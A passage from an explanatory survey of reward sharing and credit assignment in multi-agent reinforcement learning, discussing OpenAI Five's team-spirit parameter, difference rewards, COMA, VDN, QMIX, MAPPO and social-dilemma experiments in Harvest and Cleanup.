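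The early advantage of low τ fits the gradient-variance explanation, and the shift towards 0.5 supports raising τ as agents improve. However, the experiment stopped at a rating of 175, far short of expert play and 79 points below the version that beat the world champions. That gap is equivalent to more than nine successive versions, each beating the previous one 80% of the time. Rerun was already at 210 when its designers first raised τ, so the comparison did not cover the stage at which they made the change.

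The test also used only an eighth of Rerun's batch size, the amount of play that goes into each adjustment of the network. Larger batches average out more of the noise from team-mates' rewards, so a high τ might have done less harm early in training at Rerun's batch size. The researchers could not repeat every experiment, but they estimated from four runs with identical settings that ratings vary by about 2 points by chance. This makes small differences between neighbouring values of τ hard to interpret.

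### Teamwork as observers described it

The best-known description of low team spirit is in Gershgorn's (2018) Quartz article, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, which reported that the agents at first learned to act selfishly and steal kills from each other. The hero that lands the final blow on an enemy collects a reward, so at τ = 0 an agent can gain by letting a team-mate do most of the damage and then landing that blow itself. At τ = 1 the immediate reward is the same whichever hero lands the blow. The engineer Brooke Chan told Gershgorn that the agents began "saving one another" and working together in fights as OpenAI raised team spirit. The formula predicts this change, but the agents were also becoming more skilled as τ rose, and the article gives no counts of stolen kills or rescues at different settings.

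Blitz, a professional Dota commentator who played against the agents in June 2018, said they felt "like five selfless players that know a good general strategy". OpenAI noted that the team repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's. It also gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which usually get resources last on human teams. According to OpenAI, this let the team's damage peak sooner, so the team could win fights while it had the advantage.

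When the reward for 100 gold is the same whichever hero collects it, the best recipient is the hero that can do most for the team with it. That may be the strongest hero, so a high τ does not require agents to share gold with support heroes. In the main run, Berner and colleagues saw that early in training the agents favoured large group fights over saving up resources. As the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. The researchers called the style of play "difficult to analyze rigorously" and thought the detailed rewards had probably influenced it.

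At one stage all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the gold available in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues treated this as a problem of exploration rather than of too much team spirit, meaning that the agents had settled on a decent strategy and stopped trying better ones. They therefore assigned each hero at random to certain lanes during training and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere. A hero lost about 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, before rewards were shared with the team, which was more than the 5 it got for winning. When they later trained agents with and without these assignments, they found little difference.

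Other features of the game encouraged heroes to attack together. Until August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas the normal game gives the whole team one courier that can die. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a report on two defeats by professional teams, attributes the agents' "signature high-pressure playstyle" to the extra couriers. They brought a constant supply of healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

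Hand-written rules controlled what the heroes bought, so some apparently unselfish behaviour was not learned. The rules assigned the purchase of items that benefit the whole team, such as wards (which reveal part of the map), according to each hero's predicted wealth at the end of the match. The designers based this on human play, in which the poorest heroes usually buy these items.

In April 2019, OpenAI let people play alongside the agents. The commentator Sheever said afterwards that the agent-controlled hero Viper "gave his life for me at some point". In training at τ = 1, one hero's death lowers every team member's reward by 0.2, so dying to save a team-mate from certain death leaves the penalty unchanged, and any further benefit to the team is a net gain. At τ = 0.3, the hero that dies loses 0.76 and gains only 0.06 from the rescue. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves,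 so the habit apparently carried over to a human partner. But this is a single anecdote, and a hero can also die near a team-mate in a failed attack.

### Drawing team spirit at random

Early in their work with team spirit, Berner and colleagues tried picking τ at random from four values at the start of each training game and telling the agents which one applied. They hoped that mixing very selfish and very selfless games would expose the agents to different styles of play. After a short trial, they decided that it was not helping and turned it off. They give no ratings for the trial, so it is weak evidence on whether random team spirit could work with more training.

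In the experiment, the network represented each value of τ by 128 learned numbers. OpenAI's method for modifying a partly trained network could not easily remove them, so the researchers left one set in place permanently. Much later, a team member debugging another problem replaced these numbers with zeros, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse, and the researchers never found out why setting them to zero helped. They suspected that training had missed the improvement because it raised the chance of winning but left the total of the detailed rewards about the same.

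### The Divine Rapier

The reward mix may also have caused a problem in Rerun with one item, the Divine Rapier. This valuable item drops when its owner dies, and any hero on either team can then pick it up. As Rerun's agents began to use it, their rewards and their ratings against the reference opponents both fell. When the researchers repeated the run without the item, the ratings kept rising.

The original OpenAI Five did not have this problem. Its designers added the Rapier on November 28, 2018, after τ had reached 1, whereas in Rerun the item was available from the start, when τ was 0.3. Berner and colleagues suspected that this difference was the cause. An item that can change hands so easily may make rewards more variable, which would make it harder for the network to learn the reliable estimates of future reward that the training algorithm needs as a baseline.

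This reverses the usual relationship between team spirit and noise. Sharing reward adds noise when team-mates' rewards vary independently, but reduces it when one hero's gain is another's loss. Suppose the Rapier brings its holder a reward of V and is equally likely to end up with any of the team's five heroes. At τ = 0, each hero gets V a fifth of the time, a variance of 0.16V². At τ = 1, every hero gets V/5 whoever holds the item, so the variance is zero. In between, the variance is 0.16V²(1 − τ)², which is about half its τ = 0 value at τ = 0.3 and 4% of it at τ = 0.8.

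On this account, transfers of the Rapier between team-mates should have caused trouble at τ = 0.3 and almost none at τ = 0.8. Sharing reward within the team does not reduce the noise when an enemy picks the Rapier up. The original agents had also trained for five months before they first encountered the Rapier, and their greater skill might have protected them at any τ. Training Rerun with the Rapier and τ = 1 from the start would have helped to separate these explanations, but Berner and colleagues describe only the comparison without the Rapier.

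### The same method in other tasks

*Megaverse* (2021), which introduced a fast simulator for training agents in three-dimensional worlds, tested team spirit outside Dota 2. It trained teams of two and four agents, raising τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Sharing rewards improved the performance of both team sizes in tower building, but made no difference or made the results worse in every other task.

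According to the researchers, this happened because agents could score fairly well in most of these tasks while ignoring one another. The shared reward had little cooperation to encourage, and it still made credit assignment harder. Gradually raising τ does not remove that difficulty, because by the end of the schedule each agent's reward again depends as much on its team-mates' results as on its own.

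## Finding out who earned a shared reward

Several methods address credit assignment directly by keeping the team reward as the objective and estimating how much each agent contributed to it. These estimates can help an agent that cannot tell whether its actions matter, but not one whose own reward favours idleness.

### Lazy agents and free riders

A *lazy agent* contributes little because a shared reward gives it no clear learning signal, whereas a *free rider* does so because it would bear the burden of contributing itself but share the gain with its team-mates. Both stand idle while their team-mates work, so an observer cannot easily tell them apart.

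Suppose two robots, A and B, deliver parcels. B can work, which adds one parcel to the day's total, or idle. A's deliveries vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5. If both robots receive the total as their reward, B earns 1 more on average by working, but it needs about 200 days of each action for that difference to reach two standard errors. In the meantime, B may learn to idle and become a "lazy agent". Better credit assignment fixes this problem. Subtracting A's deliveries from B's reward leaves 1 for working and 0 for idling, so B needs only one day of each to detect the difference.

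Suppose that each robot's reward is half the total, minus the battery charge it uses, and that B uses 0.8 in a day's work. Working earns B 0.5, so B loses 0.3, although the pair gains 0.2. B would need about 560 days each of working and idling to detect its loss if the signal included A's deliveries, but only one day of each if it didn't. Better credit assignment therefore makes B learn sooner to idle and free-ride on A's deliveries.

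The designer has to change B's objective to make it work. Under the team-spirit formula, B gets more reward from working than from not working once τ exceeds 0.75. Rewarding B for its effect on the pair's total reward, including the penalties for battery use, would also make it work, but only because this replaces B's objective with the team's.

Researchers do not always distinguish between the two failures. For instance, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as ones that "contribute little while relying on others", a description that fits free riders equally well.

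The term "lazy agent" comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). The DeepMind researchers trained pairs of agents on simple maze tasks. When a single learner controlled both agents, it sometimes found a policy in which one was active and the other did almost nothing. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration got in its way and lowered the team reward, so the second agent learned to keep still. The researchers compare this to a football team in which the weaker scorer learns to stop shooting.

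In this account, noise can cause laziness, but a player can also become lazy when each player's contribution is estimated perfectly. The team scores more, for now, when the weaker player leaves the shooting to its team-mate. The weaker player then never gets the practice that would make it useful.

### Difference rewards

A slightly larger example shows how the main methods work. Three agents each choose whether to work or idle. A working alone earns the team 4, and B working alone earns it 2. Together they earn 10, because B also loads parcels for A. C adds 2 whatever the others do. In one episode, A and B work while C idles, so the team earns 10. The methods turn that result into different signals:

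| Signal | A (works) | B (works) | C (idles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| COMA's advantage, if each agent works half the time | +4 | +3 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A *difference reward* is the team reward minus what the team would have received without the agent, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it:

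D_i = G(all) − G(without i)

Without A, the team would have earned 2 instead of 10, so A receives 8. Without B, it would have earned 4, so B receives 6. Removing C changes nothing, so C receives 0. The three rewards add up to 14 because A and B each get full credit for the 4 that they can only earn together. This does no harm, since the rewards are training signals and don't have to add up to the team's reward.

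Difference rewards leave the team's goal unchanged. G(without i) is the same whatever agent i does, so any change in i's action changes the team reward and i's difference reward by the same amount. If C works, for example, the team reward rises from 10 to 12 and C's difference reward rises from 0 to 2. The subtraction removes only the variation that C cannot influence. If A and B each work at random half the time, C needs about 28 trials of each action to detect the effect of working on the team reward, but only one trial of each with the difference reward.

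Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, distinguish two properties of a reward. A reward is "factored" if an action that increases the agent's reward always benefits the team too. Its "learnability" is the strength of the agent's own effect on it relative to the noise from other agents. Team reward is factored, but it becomes less learnable as the team grows. Difference rewards are also factored and usually much more learnable, though some noise generally remains. In the example, A's difference reward for working is 8 if B works and 4 if B idles.

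Tumer and Wolpert tested the idea on 100 agents, each controlling one faulty measuring device. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a group, and the team's aim was to bring the group's average error close to zero. Agents trained on team reward had difficulty learning. Agents did best with a version of the difference reward that subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions. With 1,000 agents, this version's error was up to twenty times smaller than the error from a simple search that tried random changes and kept any that helped.

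The calculation requires knowing what would have happened without each agent, which in a simulator takes a separate run per agent. If C cannot be removed, the designer also has to decide what "without C" means, for example by choosing a default action for it. In a task with many steps, the comparison should cover the rest of the episode, because an agent's actions affect the later situations in which the subtracted term is calculated.

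Removing an agent can also put its team-mates in a situation they never trained for. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tried difference rewards in a team where several agents each described one region of a scan and another agent combined their findings. A regional agent's measured contribution depended partly on how well the combining agent handled a missing description.

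### COMA's counterfactual baseline

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method for making this kind of comparison without extra simulations or a default action. COMA trains a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the team's expected return from the current state and every agent's action. It uses the critic only during training, and the trained agents act on their own observations.

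To find C's signal in the example, COMA takes the critic's estimate for what the agents actually did, which is 10 if the critic is accurate. It then holds A's and B's actions fixed and averages the estimates over C's possible actions, weighted by how often C currently chooses them. Idling would give 10 and working 12, so the average is 11. Subtracting this *counterfactual baseline* gives C an advantage of −1, which makes idling less likely. Had C worked, its advantage would have been +1. In symbols, with Q for the critic's estimate, **u** for all the actions, **u**₋ᵢ for those of the other agents and π_i for agent i's policy, the advantage is

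A_i = Q(s, **u**) − Σ_u′ π_i(u′) Q(s, (**u**₋ᵢ, u′))

The baseline is the same whichever action C takes. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so subtracting the same amount from every action's value doesn't change the average update. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA therefore follows the team's objective and, under standard assumptions, reaches a policy that no small change can improve. In practice, the critic's values are only estimates, and errors in them can mislead the agents.

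They tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with one agent per unit and a reward that all units shared. These are the average percentages of battles won over 35 training runs:

| Battle | Separate critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
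| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The columns for separate and central critics show the better of two versions. COMA's counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points to the central critic's results. In three of the four battles, however, giving the critic a view of the whole game improved results more. In the battle with mixed units, COMA still did worse than hand-written rules for running forward and attacking one enemy at a time.

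### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Another family of methods builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action, meaning the future return from taking it, and usually picks the action with the highest value. A team needs a value for every combination of its agents' actions. There are 8 combinations in the example, but ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each. Splitting the team's value into one part per agent avoids listing every combination.

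Sunehag and colleagues' *value-decomposition network*, or VDN, represents the team's value as a sum:

Q_team = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

Each agent's term depends only on its own observations and actions. After each step, the learning algorithm compares the sum of the terms with the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows, and adjusts all the terms to reduce the difference. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes credit as depending on how well an agent's own state and action predict the team's return; no agent receives a reward of its own. Because the terms are added, the agents can maximise the sum by each choosing the action that maximises its own term.

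A sum cannot represent the extra 4 that A and B earn only when both work. If all combinations occur equally often, the closest VDN can get is:

| Who works | Team reward | VDN's closest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| A | 4 | 5 |
| A and B | 10 | 9 |
| All three | 12 | 11 |

In these estimates, working adds 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so all three learn to work. The errors matter if the team can choose a different job. A team trained with VDN would take one with a guaranteed reward of 11.5, although working together on the original job would bring 12.

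*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-agent game in which one agent first chooses between a certain team reward of 7 and a second game. The second game pays 8 if both agents choose correctly and at most 1 otherwise. VDN estimated the second game's best outcome at 6.5, so it chose the certain 7. QMIX estimated that outcome correctly and earned 8.

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the agents' values. The combination must be *monotonic*, meaning that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. QMIX enforces this by keeping the network's weights at zero or above, and a second network sets those weights from the full state of the game. In the parcel example, QMIX can represent every team reward exactly, including the joint bonus. Agents can still choose separately, because the team's value is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued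 action.

The monotonic rule fails when an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same moment. Suppose C blocks a doorway when all three work, so the team earns only 7. C should then work if A or B idles, but idle if both work. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer account of QMIX, explains that the method preserves the order of each agent's actions while the others' actions stay fixed. QMIX therefore has to rank C's two actions the same way in both cases. If C can see beforehand whether the others are about to work, QMIX can rank them differently, because C's values can depend on its observations. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) was an early attempt to widen the range of team values that such methods can handle.

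Experiments supported both methods. Sunehag and colleagues ran VDN on seven two-player maze tasks, ten times each. With or without further refinements, it performed much better than either a single learner controlling both agents or two independent learners trained on the team reward. In one task, agents fetched items and returned them to base for a shared reward. Each agent's learned value rose just before that agent delivered an item, even though nothing in the reward showed which agent had earned it.

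Even with VDN, one agent still became lazy in the hardest version of the fetching task, where both agents had to use a single corridor. The problem disappeared when the agents shared network weights, so that each could use what the other had learned. This fits the football example, in which the weaker player lacks practice. Sharing weights caused trouble in another task, where one agent's actions were worth ten times as much as the other's.

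Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX with VDN and independent learners in six StarCraft II battles. QMIX did best overall, and its lead was largest when the army contained different types of unit. In those battles, it learned to block the enemy's close-combat units with its own while its long-range units fired from safety. Tests of simplified versions showed that this success required both the non-linear combination and access to the full game state. Without the game state, QMIX did about as well as VDN or only slightly better.

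### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, divides the whole team reward among the agents. If the agents join the team one at a time, each agent's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the reward, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. In the example, A adds 4 if it arrives before B and 8 if it arrives after, for an average of 6. B adds 2 or 6, for an average of 4. C is idle and adds nothing, so its value is 0, and the three values sum to the team's reward of 10.

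Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the reward for every possible group of agents. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million, whereas difference rewards for twenty agents need only 21 results. Practical methods therefore estimate Shapley values. *MARS-RA* (2026) still uses one of these methods, SQDDPG, for comparison in control tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, also includes related methods.

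A fair division is not necessarily a good training signal. Suppose A could switch to a technique that earns 8 alone but only 9 with B. The team's reward would fall from 10 to 9, and A's difference reward would correctly fall from 8 to 7. But A's Shapley value would rise from 6 to 7.5, because the average includes the orders in which A arrives first. Using raw Shapley values as rewards can therefore change what the team learns to do.

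### The success of simpler critics

Within a few years, other methods were outperforming COMA. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier comparison in which QMIX clearly beat COMA on StarCraft. In the paper's own experiments, even QMIX was often no better than a method with no explicit credit assignment.

That method, MAPPO, applies PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to every agent. All agents train on the team reward, and a central critic estimates how well the team should expect to do from the current situation. Unlike COMA's critic, it ignores which actions the agents have just chosen. A variant called IPPO gives the critic only the agent's own observations. Some of the results were:

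| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | Value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 27 marines against 30 (% won) | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 (QMIX) |
| StarCraft II, "corridor" (% won) | 100 | 98.4 | 84.4 (QMIX) |
| StarCraft II, 10 marines against 11 (% won) | 96.9 | 93.0 | 95.3 (QMIX) |
| Hanabi, 2 players (average score out of 25) | 23.9 | 24.0 | 23.8 (VDN) |
| Hanabi, 5 players (average score out of 25) | 23.0 | 20.8 | 21.3 (VDN) |

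The best version of MAPPO equalled or beat QMIX's typical win rate on all 23 StarCraft II maps, though usually by a small margin. In a football exercise with three attackers and one defender, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. Yu and colleagues tuned both methods with equal effort.

This success is surprising given the parcel example. If every agent works half the time, the team earns 5 on average. After an episode worth 10, MAPPO's baseline would give all three agents an advantage of +5, including C, which did nothing. Over many episodes, C's advantage still averages −1 for idling and +1 for working, as in COMA. MAPPO therefore needs enough episodes for the noise to average out. The noise also shrinks as team-mates improve and behave more predictably. IPPO's weaker results with 27 marines and with five Hanabi players suggest that a view of the whole game matters more in some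 larger teams.

MAPPO and QMIX are now standard points of comparison. *MAGIC* (2026), which rewards agents for influencing their team-mates in useful ways, builds on MAPPO and uses QMIX as its example of value decomposition. Researchers are also still improving QMIX. *QSIM* (2026) addresses QMIX's tendency to overestimate values, which arises because the highest of many noisy estimates is often too high. The modified version won more StarCraft battles, and its results varied less between runs.

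Whether QMIX or MAPPO performs better depends on the task and on tuning. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) found QMIX consistently strong in a simplified StarCraft, while MAPPO learned unsteadily, probably because of poorly chosen settings.

Explicit counterfactuals are also still in use. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a number from −10 to 10 to match and rewarded all of them according to the team's total squared error. Standard policy-gradient methods quickly got worse as the number of agents grew. Simulating three alternatives for each agent gave a much clearer signal, but for ten agents this would take 31 simulator runs per update instead of one. The researchers therefore trained models to predict how the observed reward would have changed if an agent had acted differently. With these models, their method beat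 all the others for the same amount of real experience. The task suits this approach unusually well, because the agents' errors add up and no agent's best answer depends on the others.

### Cleaning the signal or changing the objective

Difference rewards and COMA keep the team's objective and remove noise from the signal. VDN and QMIX also optimize the team's objective, within the limits of what they can represent. A reward mix with τ below 1 makes the signal less noisy by changing the objective.

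Suppose the simulator in the parcel example credits each parcel to the agent that delivers it. When A and B both work, A delivers 8 parcels and B, which also loads parcels for A, delivers 2. If B stopped loading for A, it could deliver 3, but A would deliver only 4, and the team's total would fall from 10 to 7. Under individual reward, B learns to stop helping. Under the team-spirit formula, B learns to help only if τ exceeds 0.5, no matter how long it trains. B's difference reward is 6 if it helps and 3 if it doesn't, which favours the team's best option without the noise of the full team reward.

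A reward mix is simpler than a credit-assignment method. It needs an individual reward for each agent, but no counterfactual runs or central critic. It can also reward intermediate steps, which helps when success is rare, because a credit-assignment method has nothing to assign until the team earns a reward.

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* reports problems with both team and individual reward in a game where agents collect food. On a large grid where rewards were rare, every method that used team reward struggled, including QMIX and MAPPO. In two versions of the game that required cooperation, every method that used individual reward failed. For this reason, *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends balancing the two rewards to combine individual specialisation with collaboration.

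Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, found that two agents scored far higher when they split intermediate rewards than when each kept its own. The agents played Overcooked, a cooking game, in a kitchen where one had to pass ingredients over a counter to the other. Delivering a soup earned a reward of 20, which the agents always split equally. Intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot, earned smaller rewards. When the agents split these too, they scored 65.6 on average over five training runs. When only the agent that performed the step received them, the average was 0.4. With no intermediate rewards, the agents scored nothing.

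In terms of team spirit, this compares τ = 1 with τ = 0 for the intermediate rewards, while the team's total stays the same. At τ = 0, the agent that passed the ingredients earned nothing for it, and in a related test it largely stopped supplying them. Giving a reward to whoever triggered it therefore assigns credit poorly. A difference reward would have credited the supplier, because the cook would have had nothing to put in the pot without the supplier's ingredients.

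Raising τ to 1 during training, as in OpenAI Five, can give agents a clear signal early and the right objective at the end. The timing makes sense because, as Wang and colleagues note, a shared reward is noisiest early in training, when agents try many random actions. By the time τ is high, team-mates are more predictable and each agent already has basic skills.

This works only if the agents can still change their habits. In the parcel example, B would first learn to deliver its own parcels and would have to start helping A once τ passed 0.5. If B had stopped trying to help by then, it couldn't learn from experience that helping now increased its reward. The early skills must also remain useful under the team's objective, and training at high τ must last long enough to correct the selfish habits. Even then, a large team may need very large batches of play or a credit-assignment method to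 cope with the noise at τ = 1.

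## How much sharing a social dilemma needs

To make a free rider contribute, the designer has to change its reward. In the public goods game, the designer can calculate how large the change must be with a line of algebra, but researchers have to measure it in simulated worlds where agents move about, find food and learn by trial and error. Most have used versions of Harvest and Cleanup, the two orchard games in which McKee and colleagues' selfish agents did badly.

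### Harvest and Cleanup

Both worlds are small grids in which agents collect apples worth 1 each. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with five agents and 1,000-step episodes.

In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares. With three or more nearby, the chance is 5% per step, so a replacement takes 20 steps on average. With two it takes 50 steps, and with one it takes 200. With none, the apple never grows back. An agent that eats the last apples in a patch gets their full value at once, but everyone loses the future apples, so cooperating means leaving some apples uneaten.

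In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows apple growth, which stops when waste covers 40% of the water. Each episode begins just past that point, so no agent can eat until one has gone to clean the river. Cooperating means cleaning, which earns no reward and makes the cleaner miss the apples that others eat in the meantime.

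In both worlds, an agent can also fine another. This costs the agent 1 and the target 50.

The selfish agents that Hughes and colleagues trained did not find a good outcome in either world. But the number of agents matters a lot. Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents in a similar version of Harvest, starting with one and adding more. Total reward held up with two to four agents but collapsed with five or more, because they ate every apple early and left nothing to regrow. An agent that strips a patch bears the whole loss if it is alone, but only about a seventh of it if it is one of seven.

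### Prosocial agents in the stag hunt

One early remedy came from a simpler game, the stag hunt, in which two players each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or to forage alone. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave each player 2 if both hunted. A player that foraged got 1 whatever the other did, and a player that hunted alone got a lower payoff, which they varied. The obstacle to cooperation is the risk of hunting alone. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts, so this is not a social dilemma in the usual sense.

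Suppose a player that hunts alone gets a reward of −2. Hunting is then the better choice for a selfish player only if its partner hunts with a probability of at least 75%. Learners that start by playing randomly see their partners hunt about half the time, so they drift towards foraging, which makes hunting even riskier.

Peysakhovich and Lerer made agents prosocial by giving a partner's reward the same weight as their own (τ = 1 for a pair). The required probability that the partner hunts falls to 37.5%, because the agent now also loses reward when it leaves its partner to hunt alone. If a lone hunter gets −10, the required probability is 92% for a selfish agent and 46% for a prosocial one.

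They proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. In simulations, one prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as two did. That agent could also raise its own individual reward, because its partner learned to hunt too.

Larger groups were harder to shift toward cooperation. Making one of five agents prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt if the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence if everyone played with everyone. In another game, where the group's success depended on whichever member made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated badly. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that in a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a lone prosocial agent. In Cleanup, such an agent might clean while the others ate.

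### Guilt and envy

For Harvest and Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues borrowed a rule from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes. An *inequity-averse* agent loses reward both when it is behind others and when it is ahead of them:

U_i = ρ_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(ρ_j − ρ_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(ρ_i − ρ_j, 0)

The sums run over the other agents j. α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Because agents eat apples at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

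This is a reward mix whose weights depend on who is ahead. For an agent ahead of all the others, the formula reduces to (1 − β)ρ_i plus β times the others' mean, which is ordinary sharing with s = 1 − β. For an agent behind all the others, it becomes (1 + α)ρ_i minus α times their mean. The trailing agent therefore loses reward whenever another agent eats an apple, an effect that no τ between 0 and 1 can produce.

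Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned, and the group collected far more apples than groups of selfish agents did. Cleaning makes apples for the others to eat, so it is the fastest way for a guilty agent to stop being ahead. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so most of the group had to be guilty for it to work.

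Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent among five was enough to help. The researchers got their best results with α = 5. At that setting, an agent that trails one other by 20 loses 25 at every step, while issuing a fine reduces its reward by only 1. The envious agent learned to fine agents that ate too much, and the others learned restraint. This was very wasteful, because each fine wiped out the reward from 50 apples.

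Some of the improvement came from the timing of the penalty. Eating too many apples brings reward immediately but does its damage later, which makes the connection hard for a learning algorithm to find. Guilt and envy bring a penalty almost immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, its benefit disappeared. Because the early penalty also made the dilemma easier to learn, their results do not show how much sharing the dilemma itself requires.

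### Measuring the self-interest level

Willis and colleagues tried to measure directly how much sharing is needed. Their *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still learns to cooperate. They tested versions of the two apple worlds, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, with seven agents and 2,000 steps per episode. Each agent trained its own network with PPO so that agents could take on different roles.

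They first trained the agents to be selfish, adding one agent at a time. Learning to clean from scratch was so hard that they started Clean Up with a policy that could already clean and harvest. They then introduced sharing and lowered s in steps from 0.77 to 1/7 (full team reward), training for 9,000 episodes at each step. They used five random seeds and took s* to be the largest s at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best result.

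| s | Team spirit τ | Exchange rate | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.78 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, all five groups had recovered by s = 0.29, where the average total was nearly twice the average total at s = 0.33. Willis and colleagues therefore put s* between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and they put it between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The lower ends of these ranges correspond to τ of about 0.82 and 0.88. At those values, another agent's apple counts for 40% as much as an agent's own in Commons Harvest and 50% as much in Clean Up.

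The difference between the two worlds is uncertain. The researchers counted a result as worse than the best if its p-value was below 0.1, and the Clean Up result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, both worlds would have had the same estimate. The agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached each lower value of s, so practice may account for some of the gain, though probably not most of it. In separate runs at fixed values of s, selfish agents never learned to cooperate, while agents at s* did.

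Starting with selfish policies makes this a hard test. As in the stag hunt, the same reward mix can support two stable patterns, one where everyone holds back and one where everyone grabs. Agents that haven't yet settled into either pattern may reach the cooperative one by luck. Agents that already grab will change only if holding back benefits them while the others are still grabbing. In the separate runs, the agents had previously played only alone, and they learned to cooperate even at an s slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. So s* is the level of self-interest at which a group can still unlearn selfish habits, and a group without such habits may need less sharing.

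In both worlds, the agents in those runs also did better at s* than with full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that letting agents keep more of their own reward made credit assignment easier and laziness less likely. The rough estimate used earlier for independent rewards supports this. With seven agents, learning a purely individual skill takes about twice as many trials at an exchange rate of 2.5 as it does without sharing, 2.5 times as many at a rate of 2, and 7 times as many under full team reward. Once agents share enough to make cooperation worthwhile, further sharing mostly adds noise. However, each setting had only five runs, and in the main experiment the values tested just below s* did not give significantly worse results.

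A group can also reach s* without collecting as much reward as its environment allows. The seven agents in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples in total than one trained agent had collected alone. Under full team reward, all seven would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner and left the harvesting to the seventh. The estimates of s* therefore depend on what PPO can learn as well as on the incentives.

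In recordings from Clean Up made at the end of selfish training, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared and went back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples, so it earned no individual reward for harvesting, but it received a share of the reward for every apple the others ate. At s = 0.25, that share would be an eighth of the apple's reward, and the eater would keep a quarter.

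The effect of group size on s* depends on who benefits from cooperation and who shares with whom. Suppose agents sit in a ring, and each can pay 1 to give its right-hand neighbour 3. If everyone splits the shared part of its reward equally among all the others, agents will help only if s is below 0.75 in a pair, 0.33 in a group of seven and 0.03 in a group of a hundred. If each agent instead shares only with the neighbour who can help it, the threshold is 0.75 for every group size. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, makes the general point for simple games that, with suitable transfers, it need not be harder to get larger groups to cooperate, but some large groups must share almost all their rewards.

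### A dilemma that was not one

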